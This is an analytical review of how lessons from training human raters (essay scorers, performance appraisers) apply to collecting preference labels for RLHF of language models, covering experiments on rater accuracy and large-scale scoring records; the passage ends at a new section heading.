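# Scoring Human Work and Judging Optimized Model Outputs: Which Lessons of Rater Training Carry Over

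## How human work is scored and how model outputs are judged

Rater training prepares people to score work that has no answer key. A rater is anyone who scores or compares pieces of work, such as a retired teacher marking state-test essays, a manager writing an annual appraisal, or a contractor choosing between two chatbot answers. Schools and employers have studied for decades how to make raters consistent. AI developers now rely on raters too, because they train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' outputs. They have borrowed many of the older methods, including written criteria and practice cases with known answers. How much of the older research applies to judging model outputs depends on how similar that task is to scoring human work.

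### One student's essay

When a tenth-grader in Massachusetts writes an essay for the state English test, the state wants to know how well the student writes. Writing ability is therefore the construct, the quality that the score should measure. Length is not the construct, though it may catch a rater's eye. Raters can't see ability directly, as they can see a word count, so the testing programme turns it into a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. A tenth-grade essay gets one score from 1 to 5 for developing its ideas and another from 1 to 3 for standard English, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response/Open-Response Questions and Essays*.

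Two careful people can read the same rubric and disagree about what counts as a well-developed idea. Anchor responses reduce this disagreement. They are sample essays that experts have chosen to illustrate each score level, and each has a target score, which is the score the experts have fixed as correct. If a panel of senior scorers agrees on a 3 for an essay about school uniforms, then 3 is its target score, and a rater who gives it a 4 has scored it incorrectly. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the US testing organization Educational Testing Service (ETS), requires anchors to cover the different scores and different styles of answer at the same score, and to include some unusual responses, such as off-topic ones.

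Experts set target scores by judgment and sometimes get them wrong, although testing specialists often call them "true scores". In one programme that ETS describes, staff reviewed a pre-scored response if fewer than 60% of raters had given it exactly the experts' score, and replaced the response if the experts' score turned out to be wrong.

Raters have to qualify before they score live work. In Massachusetts they answer the test question themselves, go through the rubric and the anchors, score and discuss a practice pack, and then have two chances to pass by scoring a qualifying pack. Anyone who fails both cannot score that question. During practice at ETS, the trainer polls the raters on each response and then explains the score that experts had already given it. Frame-of-reference training, a method for people who rate job performance, also centres on comparing one's own score with the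 experts' score and reasons. Pass marks can be lower than an outsider might expect. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes a programme for scoring shorter written answers from 0 to 2. Raters had two sets of ten answers to try, and they qualified by matching the experts on 70% of one set with no score in that set two points out.

The scoring system assigns the essay to a rater at random and displays it on a screen with as little information about the student as possible, as ETS recommends. The rater enters two scores, and a separate rater scores the essay again, as Massachusetts requires for every high-school essay. Many programmes also add validity responses, which have known target scores, to the rater's queue without labelling them, so that supervisors can compare the rater's scores with the experts'. Supervisors also re-read some of the live work,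 and some programmes mix in essays from earlier years to check whether standards have drifted. Software now does some of the scoring. In the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, software scores written answers and routes the ones it handles with low confidence to human raters.

### One employee's appraisal

An office appraisal has a rubric but lacks many of the other scoring procedures. The US federal civil service is a convenient example because its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), publishes its full appraisal procedure, which it rewrote in 2026. One of the fictional employees in OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) is a senior program analyst.

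At the start of the year, the manager and the analyst go over a performance plan that lists the duties that count and the standard for each. At HHS, the federal health department, the plan must name critical elements, which are duties where failing one makes the employee's overall performance unsatisfactory. The manager holds monthly or quarterly check-ins and then a midyear review, keeping notes throughout. At the end of the year, the manager checks the analyst's self-assessment against those notes and any available figures. The analyst led a new reporting initiative, cut processing time by 40% and developed an agencywide dashboard. The manager compares this record with the written description of each level. At HHS, managers start from the description of expected results and look for the level that fits best. The manager then writes a narrative and proposes Level 5, outstanding.

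A panel decides whether the analyst keeps the 5. OPM's director announced in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (Kupor, 2026) that new rules would lift the ban on forcing ratings into a set distribution. According to *Changes to Performance Management*, OPM's briefing for employees, managers under the new rules rank their staff from highest to lowest, and a panel of senior employees assigns the final ratings within caps on the top levels. One training exercise in the manual has ten employees and room for two Level 5s and three Level 4s. In the expected outcome, the analyst keeps the 5, while five colleagues who had all exceeded their standards receive a Level 3, "fully successful".

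The final score therefore reflects both the quality of the analyst's work and how it compared with colleagues' work. There is no target score to check it against. One manager watched the work all year, no second manager rated it independently, and the panel depends heavily on the evidence the manager brings. OPM supplies practice cases with expected outcomes and scoring keys, but these let a trainer check a manager's judgment only on invented employees. It suggests a pass mark of 80% for certifying participants.

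### One model answer

The corresponding procedure for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two example answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests running through the presentation once, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and resting.

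A preference label records which of two or more model outputs is better. For example, a rater asked which of two outputs is more helpful might pick the warmer one. The label contains the prompt, the outputs and the winner, but in its simplest form it doesn't include how much better the winner was or why. Some developers ask raters for a score from 1 to 7 instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a comparison may hide the strength of a preference, while scores are easy to average but one rater's 5 may be another's 6.

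The developer collects many such labels and uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how raters would judge outputs they have never seen. A common design, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every output a number, called its reward. If the warm answer's reward exceeds the blunt one's by d, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the warm answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the model assigns high probability to the choices raters made. A reward of 1.7 means nothing by itself, because only differences enter the formula and the reward has no anchor responses like those that define a 4 on the Massachusetts essay scale.

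In the next stage of training, the language model generates new answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model usually limits this change (the KL penalty, named after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If raters tended to prefer warmth, the new answers will tend to be warmer, including answers to prompts that no rater saw. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developer wants.

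One variant of RLHF, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. In another, some developers have a different model supply the labels. RLHF is only one part of what follows a model's initial training on text. For tasks with checkable answers, such as many in mathematics, developers can reward correct results directly, so people's preferences matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

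Developers prepare their raters in different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two teams from 2022. At OpenAI, researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose raters partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels. Such labels, known as gold labels, serve as target scores. At Anthropic, researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement, so there was no target score to train or check a rater against.

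*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers in production keep updating the preference data and the reward models. As a result, raters may well compare outputs from a model that the previous round's labels helped to train. Scoring an essay or a year's work doesn't change that work. Students do write for the rubric, and employees do learn what a manager likes, but they have to make that adjustment themselves, whereas developers using RLHF collect labels in order to adjust the model.

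### Agreement, accuracy and two kinds of error

Agreement is how closely raters match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match the target score or the facts. If two raters both give a 4 to an essay whose target score is 3, they agree, but both are a point too high. Agreement and accuracy are easy to confuse because agreement is much easier to measure. Measuring it takes only a second rater, but accuracy can't be measured until someone has established the right answer.

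Suppose three raters score three long essays, and all three raters let length impress them.

| Essay | Target score | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The raters in the table agree perfectly, but every score is wrong, and without the target column the table would not show the problem. ETS warns for this reason that agreement between raters cannot confirm that they are using the rubric as intended. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the broader point that agreement statistics cannot establish how much inaccuracy there is, or of what type.

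The raters in the table have a shared error, such as a bias toward long essays. Individual error belongs to one rater or one moment, as when a rater marks harshly just before lunch. Let b be the shared error and s² the variance of the individual errors, and assume that the individual errors are independent and average out to zero. The average score of n raters then has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. Adding raters reduces only the second term. With b and s² both equal to 1, the expected squared error is 2 for one rater, 1.25 for four, and 1.01 for a hundred.

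Ratings of model outputs can go wrong in the same way, and the mistake then carries into training. If a prompt asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, one output might give only the correct year, 1932, while another gives 1923, the year construction began, along with a confident paragraph of engineering detail. If five raters all choose the second output without looking up the date, the reward model gets five consistent examples favouring the wrong answer, and subsequent training pushes the language model towards more answers like it.

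### Where the comparison may break

Judging model outputs differs from most essay scoring and appraisal in four ways. First, the outputs are optimized, meaning that developers trained the model or selected the sample to score well with a rater or a reward model. Second, the construct is often in dispute, because people who understand the task equally well can want different things from a helpful answer. Third, raters may be unable to check the work, as when a program or a proof is beyond their skill. Fourth, developers collect very large numbers of labels to train other systems, so errors in the labels can pass into those systems.

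## Experiments on training raters

The clearest evidence on rater training comes from experiments in which researchers train some raters, give others no training or a different kind, and have everyone score the same work. If researchers assign the training at random, a difference in accuracy between the groups is probably due to the training rather than to differences between the raters themselves. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with students watching videotapes of managers and less often with professional essay scorers. One recent experiment trained people to give preference labels, but they compared short routes on a map rather than text.

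### Warning raters about typical errors

Early programmes used rater-error training, which warns raters about leniency (scoring everyone too high) and halo (letting one strong or weak quality affect the scores for all the others). The trainer defined these errors, showed graphs of how they appear in a set of scores, and had the raters practise spotting them. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) describes an early test that Bernardin published in 1978. Eighty college students rated their instructors after an hour of training, five minutes, or none. The more training they had, the less often their scores showed halo, leniency or bunching in the middle of the scale.

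But these patterns in the scores can be correct. Suppose an employee deserves a 4 out of 5 for each of planning, teamwork and writing. A rater who has just learned to distrust identical scores might give a 5, a 4 and a 3. This removes the halo pattern but makes two of the three scores wrong. Warnings about leniency can also make scores less accurate when a manager has a good team.

Experiments that checked scores against target scores found that training could reduce rating errors without improving accuracy. In 1980 Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to error training, an early version of frame-of-reference training, or no training. By Raczynski's account, the students with error training showed less leniency and halo, as intended, but were less accurate than both other groups. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found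 that training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Raczynski considers that accuracy measure questionable because Borman's experts used a different scale from the raters.

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, training in a common standard, both, or neither. Training in the standard raised accuracy. Error training reduced halo but did not affect accuracy, and people who received both kinds rated less accurately than those trained only in the standard. Error training's failure to improve accuracy is harder to dismiss because the other method worked in the same experiment.

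The meta-analysis *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* helps explain these results. Across its ten studies, with 1,096 participants, the average correlation between the error measures and accuracy is .05, so one measure accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in the other. Low halo in a rater's scores is therefore almost no evidence that the scores are right.

A developer who tells raters not to be impressed by long answers could make the same mistake. The raters will probably choose fewer long answers, but whether they become more accurate depends on how often the longer answer was better. The developer can find that out only by checking the raters' labels on pairs with a known winner.

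### Teaching a common standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as a replacement. It gives raters a standard to apply instead of a list of habits to avoid. In the usual protocol, the trainer explains that the job is scored on several separate qualities, called dimensions. The trainer reads out the definition of each dimension and describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score on it. Next the raters watch a practice video of someone who is good at some things and poor at others, so a rater who relies on a general impression will get some of the dimensions wrong. Each rater scores the video, the scores go up on a whiteboard, and the group discusses them. Finally the trainer gives the target score for each dimension and explains it.

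The standard has to suit the form that raters fill in. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, randomly assigned 144 undergraduates to six equal groups. Half the students rated managers on seven-point scales with sample behaviours at different levels, and the other half reported how many times each manager had done particular things. One kind of training taught students to judge how good a behaviour was, while another had them memorize a list of behaviours and keep a mental count without judging. On the seven-point scales, students trained in judging were the most accurate, followed by those trained in counting and then the untrained group. On the counting form, only training in counting helped.

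A preference label is yet another kind of form. Raters who have learned to score single essays have practised matching work to a level, but choosing between two outputs doesn't require levels. Although the 1984 experiment doesn't test comparisons, it gives a reason to train raters on pairs if they will be labelling pairs.

Two meta-analyses estimate how much training helps raters. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed 29 studies of how four kinds of training affect halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy (how well raters notice and remember what happened). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the estimates for frame-of-reference training with more than four times as many studies. The effect of frame-of-reference training on rating accuracy was d = 0.83 in the 1994 meta-analysis and d = 0.50 in the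 2012 one, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019).

Here d is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation within groups. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters when d is 0.83, and about 69% when d is 0.50. Roch and colleagues suggested that the two figures differ because of sample size, the number of effects pooled and the measures of accuracy. The 2012 figure is safer to plan with because it rests on much more evidence.

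Researchers measure accuracy in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal for preference labels. Distance accuracy is the average absolute difference between a rater's scores and the target scores. Borman's version of differential accuracy is the correlation, calculated separately for each dimension, between a rater's scores for several people and those people's target scores. Suppose three employees have target scores of 2, 3 and 5 for leadership on a seven-point scale, and a rater gives them 3, 4 and 6. The average distance is one point, but the correlation is 1.

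Roch and colleagues found that frame-of-reference training appeared to improve Borman's differential accuracy most, along with behavioural accuracy, which concerns the specific behaviours raters observed. That is encouraging for preference labels, which depend on putting work in the right order. A rater who scores everything a point too high still gets every comparison right. But Borman's measure is a correlation, and across people of very different quality it can be high even when the rater can't tell the best two apart.

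It is less clear which part of the session improves ratings. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) compared the parts separately, using a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them strengthened that effect. The instructional content brought raters closer to one another but did not improve accuracy further. A developer who judges a training session only by agreement could therefore see an improvement when accuracy hadn't changed.

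Rosales Sánchez and colleagues also ran their own test, with 85 students and then 42 employees. Raters who took a combined programme, which included error training, came closest to the experts' ratings of how well a fictional employee did the assigned tasks. This conflicts with the 1983 finding that adding error training did harm. The newer evidence is weaker here because the students signed up for sessions by availability instead of being randomly assigned, and only 15 of them took the combined programme. All groups, including the untrained one, got better with each test at reporting what had happened in a short film, apparently because they were seeing the same film again.

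Training can make raters stricter without visibly improving their accuracy. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of work in medical and related education, includes an experiment with 21 physicians who scored videos of students carrying out physical examinations. Some had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored four videos and discussed the scores. The trained physicians were stricter than the untrained ones but no more accurate. With only 21 raters, an effect of the usual size would be easy to miss, so this result doesn't overturn the meta-analyses.

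### One weak performance and one strong one

Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, looked at where the benefit of frame-of-reference training falls. They pooled four studies from 2007 to 2012, with 471 undergraduates at three US universities. Most had never rated another person's performance. The researchers had randomly assigned 302 students to frame-of-reference training and 169 to a control session. Both types of session lasted about 45 minutes and were held in groups of three to ten. Both groups received the rating form and heard the definitions of the dimensions, but the control group then watched a general video about assessing performance at work.

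Every student then watched two videos of about 15 minutes each, in random order. Each video showed a senior executive playing a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate. One executive had performed below average on most dimensions and the other above average. After each video, the students scored the executive on analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity, from 1.0 to 5.0.

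The target scores came from three graduate students with an average of three years' experience as assessors, who scored each video independently and then met to agree on final scores. The weak performance got 2.7 on four dimensions and 3.5 on interpersonal sensitivity, for an average of 2.86. The strong one got between 3.5 and 4.0 on every dimension and averaged 3.78. The two executives' scores on interpersonal sensitivity differed by only 0.2.

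Gorman and colleagues then split the variation in the students' ratings into parts. If all students gave the weak video one score and the strong video another, the difference between the videos would explain all of the variation. The more students disagree about that difference, or score erratically, the more of the variation falls into the other parts.

| Part of the variation in ratings | Trained | Control |
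|---|---|---|
| Difference between the weak and the strong performance | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters' differing views of how far apart the two performances were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Remaining variation, including random error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

Small sources, such as differences between dimensions, account for the rest of the variation. The university where the session took place explained 0.3% of the variation among trained students and 1.4% among the controls, so the method seems to transfer well between trainers and campuses.

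Trained students left a wider gap between the two executives' scores than untrained students did, almost entirely because they scored the weak executive lower. Both groups gave the strong executive much the same scores, but untrained students scored the weak one higher on five of six measures (the six include an overall rating). Gorman and colleagues conclude that untrained people have trouble recognizing poor work, and suggest including more examples of it in practice sessions.

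With only two videos, anything else that differed between the executives, such as age or attractiveness, could have affected the result. The control group also had no practice video, and Gorman and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the more generous scores for the weak executive. McCusker and Hauenstein's finding that practice ratings improve accuracy by themselves gives this explanation some support. A larger share of variation also doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because trained raters who exaggerated the difference between the two executives would also raise the 54.6%.

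The result is less promising for choosing between two good outputs than for choosing between a good one and a bad one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an untrained rater gives a weak output 3.3 on average and a strong one 3.8, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.7. The rater then puts the two outputs in the right order about 69% of the time. If training lowers the weak output's average to 2.8 and the random error to 0.6, the figure rises to about 88%. But if both outputs are strong and their averages stay at 3.8 and 3.6 after training, the same reduction in error raises the figure only from about 58% to 59%.

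Gorman and colleagues had no pair of strong performances, so they couldn't measure how training affects ratings of such pairs. They note a reviewer's point that sensitivity to poor work may be much less useful for promotions, where the candidates are all fairly good. A developer with a capable model faces a similar problem, because plainly bad answers become rarer as the model improves. The training might still work on pairs of good answers if raters practiced on such pairs and were told why one answer was better, but this is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

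### Training people who score essays

Scoring essays is closer to rating model outputs than scoring a staged meeting is, since both involve reading text. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) tested how little training might be enough. People with little or no experience scored 20 practice essays and learned the correct score immediately after each one. The same session served as the certification test. The 14 trainees who passed the accuracy threshold then scored other essays, and Attali compared them with 16 raters with extensive experience of the task. The two groups' scores were similar in average, spread, reliability and several measures of validity.

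The result supports combining a short training session with screening when a developer needs many raters quickly. It doesn't show how much the training helped, because the 14 newcomers were the ones who passed, and no comparison group took the test without feedback. Some of the newcomers may have been able to score well before they started.

Raczynski used a stronger design to study a narrower question. He randomly assigned 66 raters with experience of high-school scoring projects to two versions of frame-of-reference training. In one version, raters studied the materials at their own pace and met a trainer one to one at set points. In the other, a trainer led group discussions. Both versions used the same sample essays, with 18 scored examples and ten practice essays for each of four qualities (ideas, organization, style and conventions). Of the 62 raters who finished, 32 had worked at their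 own pace and 30 in groups. They all then scored the same 50 essays on whether schools should offer online courses, rating each quality from 1 to 5.

The type of training made almost no difference overall. With either method, raters had an estimated 71% chance of matching the experts' score exactly for ideas and about a 76% chance for organization. Raczynski had expected group discussion, which takes more time and money, to do better.

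Finding no difference does not show that there is none, and Raczynski calculated that the design had only a 20% chance of detecting a small effect. For ideas, though, the standard error implies a range of roughly four percentage points either way, which is narrow enough for most practical decisions. The true range may be somewhat wider, because the raters trained in six cohorts, too few to estimate the effect of each trainer.

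Raczynski's other comparison, which is more relevant to model outputs, tested whether raters did worse on essays that experts had disagreed about. Four experts had scored each essay independently. When scoring ideas, self-paced raters had an estimated 79% chance of matching the experts' score if all four experts agreed, and a 63% chance if one had differed by a point. Accuracy also dropped for raters trained through group discussion, and for organization it fell more steeply than it did for self-paced raters.

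These are also the easier cases, because Raczynski left essays on which the experts split evenly out of both the training and the test, since neither score could be called correct. The raters had also just finished training, so the percentages may overstate their accuracy in live scoring. Even so, these experienced raters missed the exact score about a quarter of the time on essays where at least three of four experts agreed, though nearly always by a single point. Both groups received training, so the experiment can't show how much either method improved on no training.

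### Teaching a rule for preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied labels closer to those that developers use. Algorithms that learn from preference labels assume a rule connecting what people value to what they choose. Researchers usually look for a rule that describes people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow the assumed rule.

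The task was a delivery game on a grid. Each move lost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. People saw two short stretches of driving and chose between them. They could choose by partial return, which means preferring the stretch that earned more points, or by regret, which means preferring the stretch that gave up fewer points compared with the best possible driving.

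The two rules can favour different drivers. Suppose both stretches last three moves and start six moves from the destination. Driver A turns away to collect two coins and ends up nine moves from the destination. Driver B heads straight for the destination and ends up three moves away. A has earned −1 and B has earned −3, so partial return favours A. But B can still finish with 44 points, the best possible total, while A can finish with 40 at most. A's regret is therefore 4 and B's is 0, so regret favours B.

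Each rule goes into the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. The partial-return rule therefore predicts that people choose A about 88% of the time, and the regret rule predicts that they choose B about 98% of the time. An algorithm based on the wrong rule will make the wrong inference from a label.

In an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 30 participants first learned how a game worked and what everything in it was worth. Ten then learned to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, with a worked example and practice with feedback, while ten controls learned neither rule. Each participant labelled 50 pairs. In both trained groups, the labels fitted the intended rule significantly better than the controls' labels did.

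Better-fitting labels did not always lead to better driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a reward function, a formula for scoring driving, on each set of labels and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving. Labels from people trained in regret did better than the controls' labels, but labels from people trained in partial return did worse. The researchers attribute the worse result to a problem in recovering the reward from that kind of label. It is an exception to their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards.

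Another experiment tested whether the training carried over to a new game with different scenery and rewards. Training in partial return shifted people's labels in the new game, but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people. Untrained people's labels also fitted the regret rule fairly well already, which left less room for training to improve the fit. The reward functions improved with both kinds of training.

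Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved labels significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well labels fitted the regret rule. The trained groups in the main experiment also got reworded questions, so the wording may account for a little of the training effect, though probably not most.

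The groups were very small. The tests treated each label as a separate observation, with up to 500 per group, but labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so the results look more significant than data from ten people can support.

This task differs greatly from judging language. The participants knew what every move, coin and destination was worth, and a computer could work out the right choice under either rule, but no one can add up the points in a sympathetic reply to a nervous speaker. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that people may find a quantity like partial return hard to grasp when they compare language-model outputs. They also note that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, and in that setting the difference between the rules largely disappears. They expect their approach to be more useful for long tasks with many steps. The finding most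 likely to carry over is that people can learn a stated rule for choosing and follow it. This does not show that the rule is a good one, and in this experiment the algorithm learned less from the labels that followed partial return more closely.

We found no controlled test from 2025 or 2026 that compared the accuracy of labels from trained and untrained raters of language-model outputs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies the related problem of assessing and paying people who provide preference labels. However, its numerical experiments use existing reward models to estimate how likely people are to prefer each output. These experiments can test a payment scheme under assumed behaviour, but they can't show how training affects raters.

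The missing experiment would need only ordinary methods. A developer could randomly assign new raters to frame-of-reference training on pairs of outputs or to an equally long session of practice without explanations. Both groups would then label pairs for which the better output is already established, including many in which both outputs are good. Training a reward model on each group's labels would show whether any gain in rater accuracy carries over to the model.

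### Fixed targets and fixed work

Each of the accuracy experiments needed a right answer before training began. Three assessors agreed on scores for the executives, at least three of four experts agreed on each essay, and the rules of the delivery game determined the answer there. Gorman and colleagues point out that target scores have problems too, since researchers define them in different ways and the experts who set them don't always agree.

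Training raters to match experts also teaches them the experts' errors. In the earlier formula for the error of an average score, b² + s²/n, successful training reduces s², the variance of individual errors, by pulling raters towards the experts. It also pulls the shared error b towards the experts' own error. Both changes help if the experts are right, but if the experts overrate confident prose, well-trained raters will overrate it too, and will agree with one another in doing so. Where experts are evenly divided about what makes an answer helpful, a trainer has to choose one view or leave the case out, as Raczynski did.

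These experiments also did not retest raters on work that had changed in response to their ratings. The executives on the tapes could not learn what trained students rewarded and adjust their next meeting, and the students in Georgia had finished their essays before the raters began. In the delivery game, the labels did train a reward function, but no one went back to judge the driving it produced. In RLHF, one round of labels can change the next round's outputs, so accuracy on a fixed set of practice cases measures only how well a rater judges the old ones.

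## Scoring records from a large school-testing programme

Most of the training experiments tested raters soon after a session, on a small number of cases. A testing company's records cover weeks of paid scoring. Corey Palermo's *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* analyses one set of these records, from English tests that about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took in spring 2017. Palermo worked for Measurement Incorporated, which did the scoring. Some of the paper's conclusions would save such a company money if adopted, for example that states may not need to require experienced raters or on-site scoring.

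The answers were short. Some questions required students to write or revise a paragraph or more, such as the introduction to a story, and others required them to analyse information or use evidence. Raters gave each answer 0, 1 or 2. Palermo left out full essays and reading questions.

### Checks before and during live scoring

Raters had two chances to reach 70% on a ten-response qualifying set, and some weak raters will pass a test this short by luck. A rater who matches the experts on 60% of responses in the long run has a 38% chance of matching them on at least seven of ten in one attempt, and a 62% chance of doing so within two attempts. These figures ignore the separate rule against two-point errors.

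In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters take a 75-response calibration test and then score 100 more responses from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. The full test was more reliable than a ten-response version and predicted later accuracy better, but the two classified raters the same way 87% of the time.

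Once qualified, raters received sets of five to ten responses to the same question. Validity responses made up 5% of the responses they scored. A second rater independently scored 15% of responses. Supervisors used the results of both checks to decide whose work to audit. Raters who had a question about an odd response could send the response to the team leader with a note.

Palermo doesn't name the programme, but the details match Smarter Balanced, a set of tests shared by several states. American Institutes for Research's *Connecticut Smarter Balanced Summative Assessments 2016–2017 Technical Report* (2018) describes how Measurement Incorporated dealt with raters who scored those tests poorly. Team leaders showed them the responses they had scored wrongly, explained the correct scores and had them change the scores they had given. If this failed, the company could dismiss the rater, delete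 the rater's scores from the affected period and send the responses to other raters.

The 5% rate limits how quickly supervisors can spot a weak rater. After 1,000 responses, a rater has scored only about 50 validity responses. Someone who is right 85% of the time could easily get 75% to 95% of those 50 right by chance. The English exam board AQA stops markers who fail a set number of hidden checks, but its *Inside assessment* (2019) reports that 95% to 99% assurance would require impossibly large samples. Supervisors therefore need other evidence too.

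Second scores help less here, because they only measure whether raters agree. In *The Quest for Consistency*, Palermo also warns against using second scores to correct only some students' results. Suppose two students write equally good answers and the first rater gives each a 0. If only one student's answer gets a second reading, the other student has no chance of moving up to a 1.

Audits can mislead if the supervisor sees the first score. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, compared two checks on 567 raters of A-levels, the exams that English students take at about 18. In the first, raters scored photocopied exam papers for which the principal examiner had set the correct scores. In the second, supervisors rescored papers and could see the rater's score. On exams with detailed, point-by-point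 rubrics, the median error was 1.4% of the maximum mark in the first check and 1.0% in the second. Raters probably looked more accurate in the second check because their scores had influenced the supervisors.

### The rater and the response

Palermo's data contain 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to 15,087 validity responses on 432 test questions. On average, a score was 0.15 points from its target. That average and the standard deviation of 0.38 imply that about 86% of scores matched the target exactly and about 1% were two points off.

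Raters can agree with each other less often than they match the target score. If two raters each match the target 86% of the time and make their errors independently, both will be right only about 74% of the time. In the Connecticut report, which also covers reading questions, pairs of raters gave the same score to 73% to 79% of short English answers on average, depending on the grade. A supervisor who treated agreement as accuracy would underestimate such raters, but shared errors would lead the supervisor to overestimate accuracy.

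Palermo then split the variation in the size of the errors among its possible sources.

| Source | Share of the variation in error |
|---|---|
| Team | 0.7% |
| Item | 2.9% |
| Rater | 2.9% |
| Individual response | 22.1% |
| Unexplained | 71.4% |

Knowing which response was scored would therefore help much more than knowing who scored it in predicting how far the score was from its target. Palermo concludes that scoring companies would gain more from improving how they handle difficult responses than from choosing raters more carefully. For example, software could send specialists the responses that raters are most likely to get wrong.

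The rater's share is small but not negligible. Palermo's estimate of the variance between raters implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. A rater one standard deviation worse than average is off by about 0.22 points per response, over a third more than the average rater's 0.16. A response one standard deviation harder than average roughly doubles the error.

Part of the large unexplained share may be chance rather than a hidden cause. Most scores were either correct or off by one point, and even a supervisor who knew that a rater had exactly a 15% chance of getting each response wrong couldn't predict which ones the rater would miss. The unexplained share also includes real causes that Palermo couldn't separate, such as one rater's difficulty with one kind of answer.

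Palermo measured the distance from the target but not its direction, so the analysis can't separate shared error from individual error. The 22% therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty a developer could remove by collecting more labels.

The order of importance was different in the A-level records. When Baird and colleagues used the principal examiner's scores, training teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation, raters for 6% and individual exam papers for 2%. Those raters scored whole papers, in which hard and easy answers may partly cancel out. They had also trained face to face in teams of about five, while Palermo's raters followed a common script in person or on video. Baird and colleagues conclude that team discussion created local standards, even though every team had the same examples and correct scores. Developers who train raters in separate groups therefore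 have reason to check whether each group has formed its own standard.

### What made a response hard to score

Responses with more sophisticated words, fewer simple sentences or more repeated vocabulary were harder to score accurately. Responses with more wrongly capitalized names or confused homophones (such as "their" for "there") were easier. Features like these, together with the type of question and the students' grade level, explained only 13% of the differences in difficulty between responses.

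Model outputs rarely contain spelling or capitalization errors, and they often use varied sentences and sophisticated words. If the same pattern holds for them, they will tend to be harder to score than students' answers. This prediction extrapolates far beyond children's paragraphs and can't be tested with Palermo's data.

Scores for writing questions were about 0.04 points further from the target than scores for research questions. Palermo suggests two reasons. Each research question had its own rubric listing the content required for full credit, while writing questions of the same type and grade range shared a general one. Writing quality is also a matter of degree, so it may be harder to score even with a good rubric.

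The A-level results fit either explanation, because the exams differed in subject as well as in rubric. Measured against the principal examiner's scores, the median error was 2.7% of the maximum mark for exams that called for one overall judgment, such as English literature, and 1.4% for exams with point-by-point rubrics, such as mathematics.

An example from the Center for Assessment gives more direct evidence for the rubric. Test developers replaced "a thorough and accurate explanation" supported by at least two details with "the required concept" and two supporting details. Changes like this raised agreement between raters by up to 30%. But a clear rubric can reward the wrong thing. For a chatbot, a developer could write the criterion "contains a correct date" more easily than "gives appropriate reassurance", and raters would probably apply it more consistently, but it might leave out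 what the user needed.

### Qualification tests and rater background

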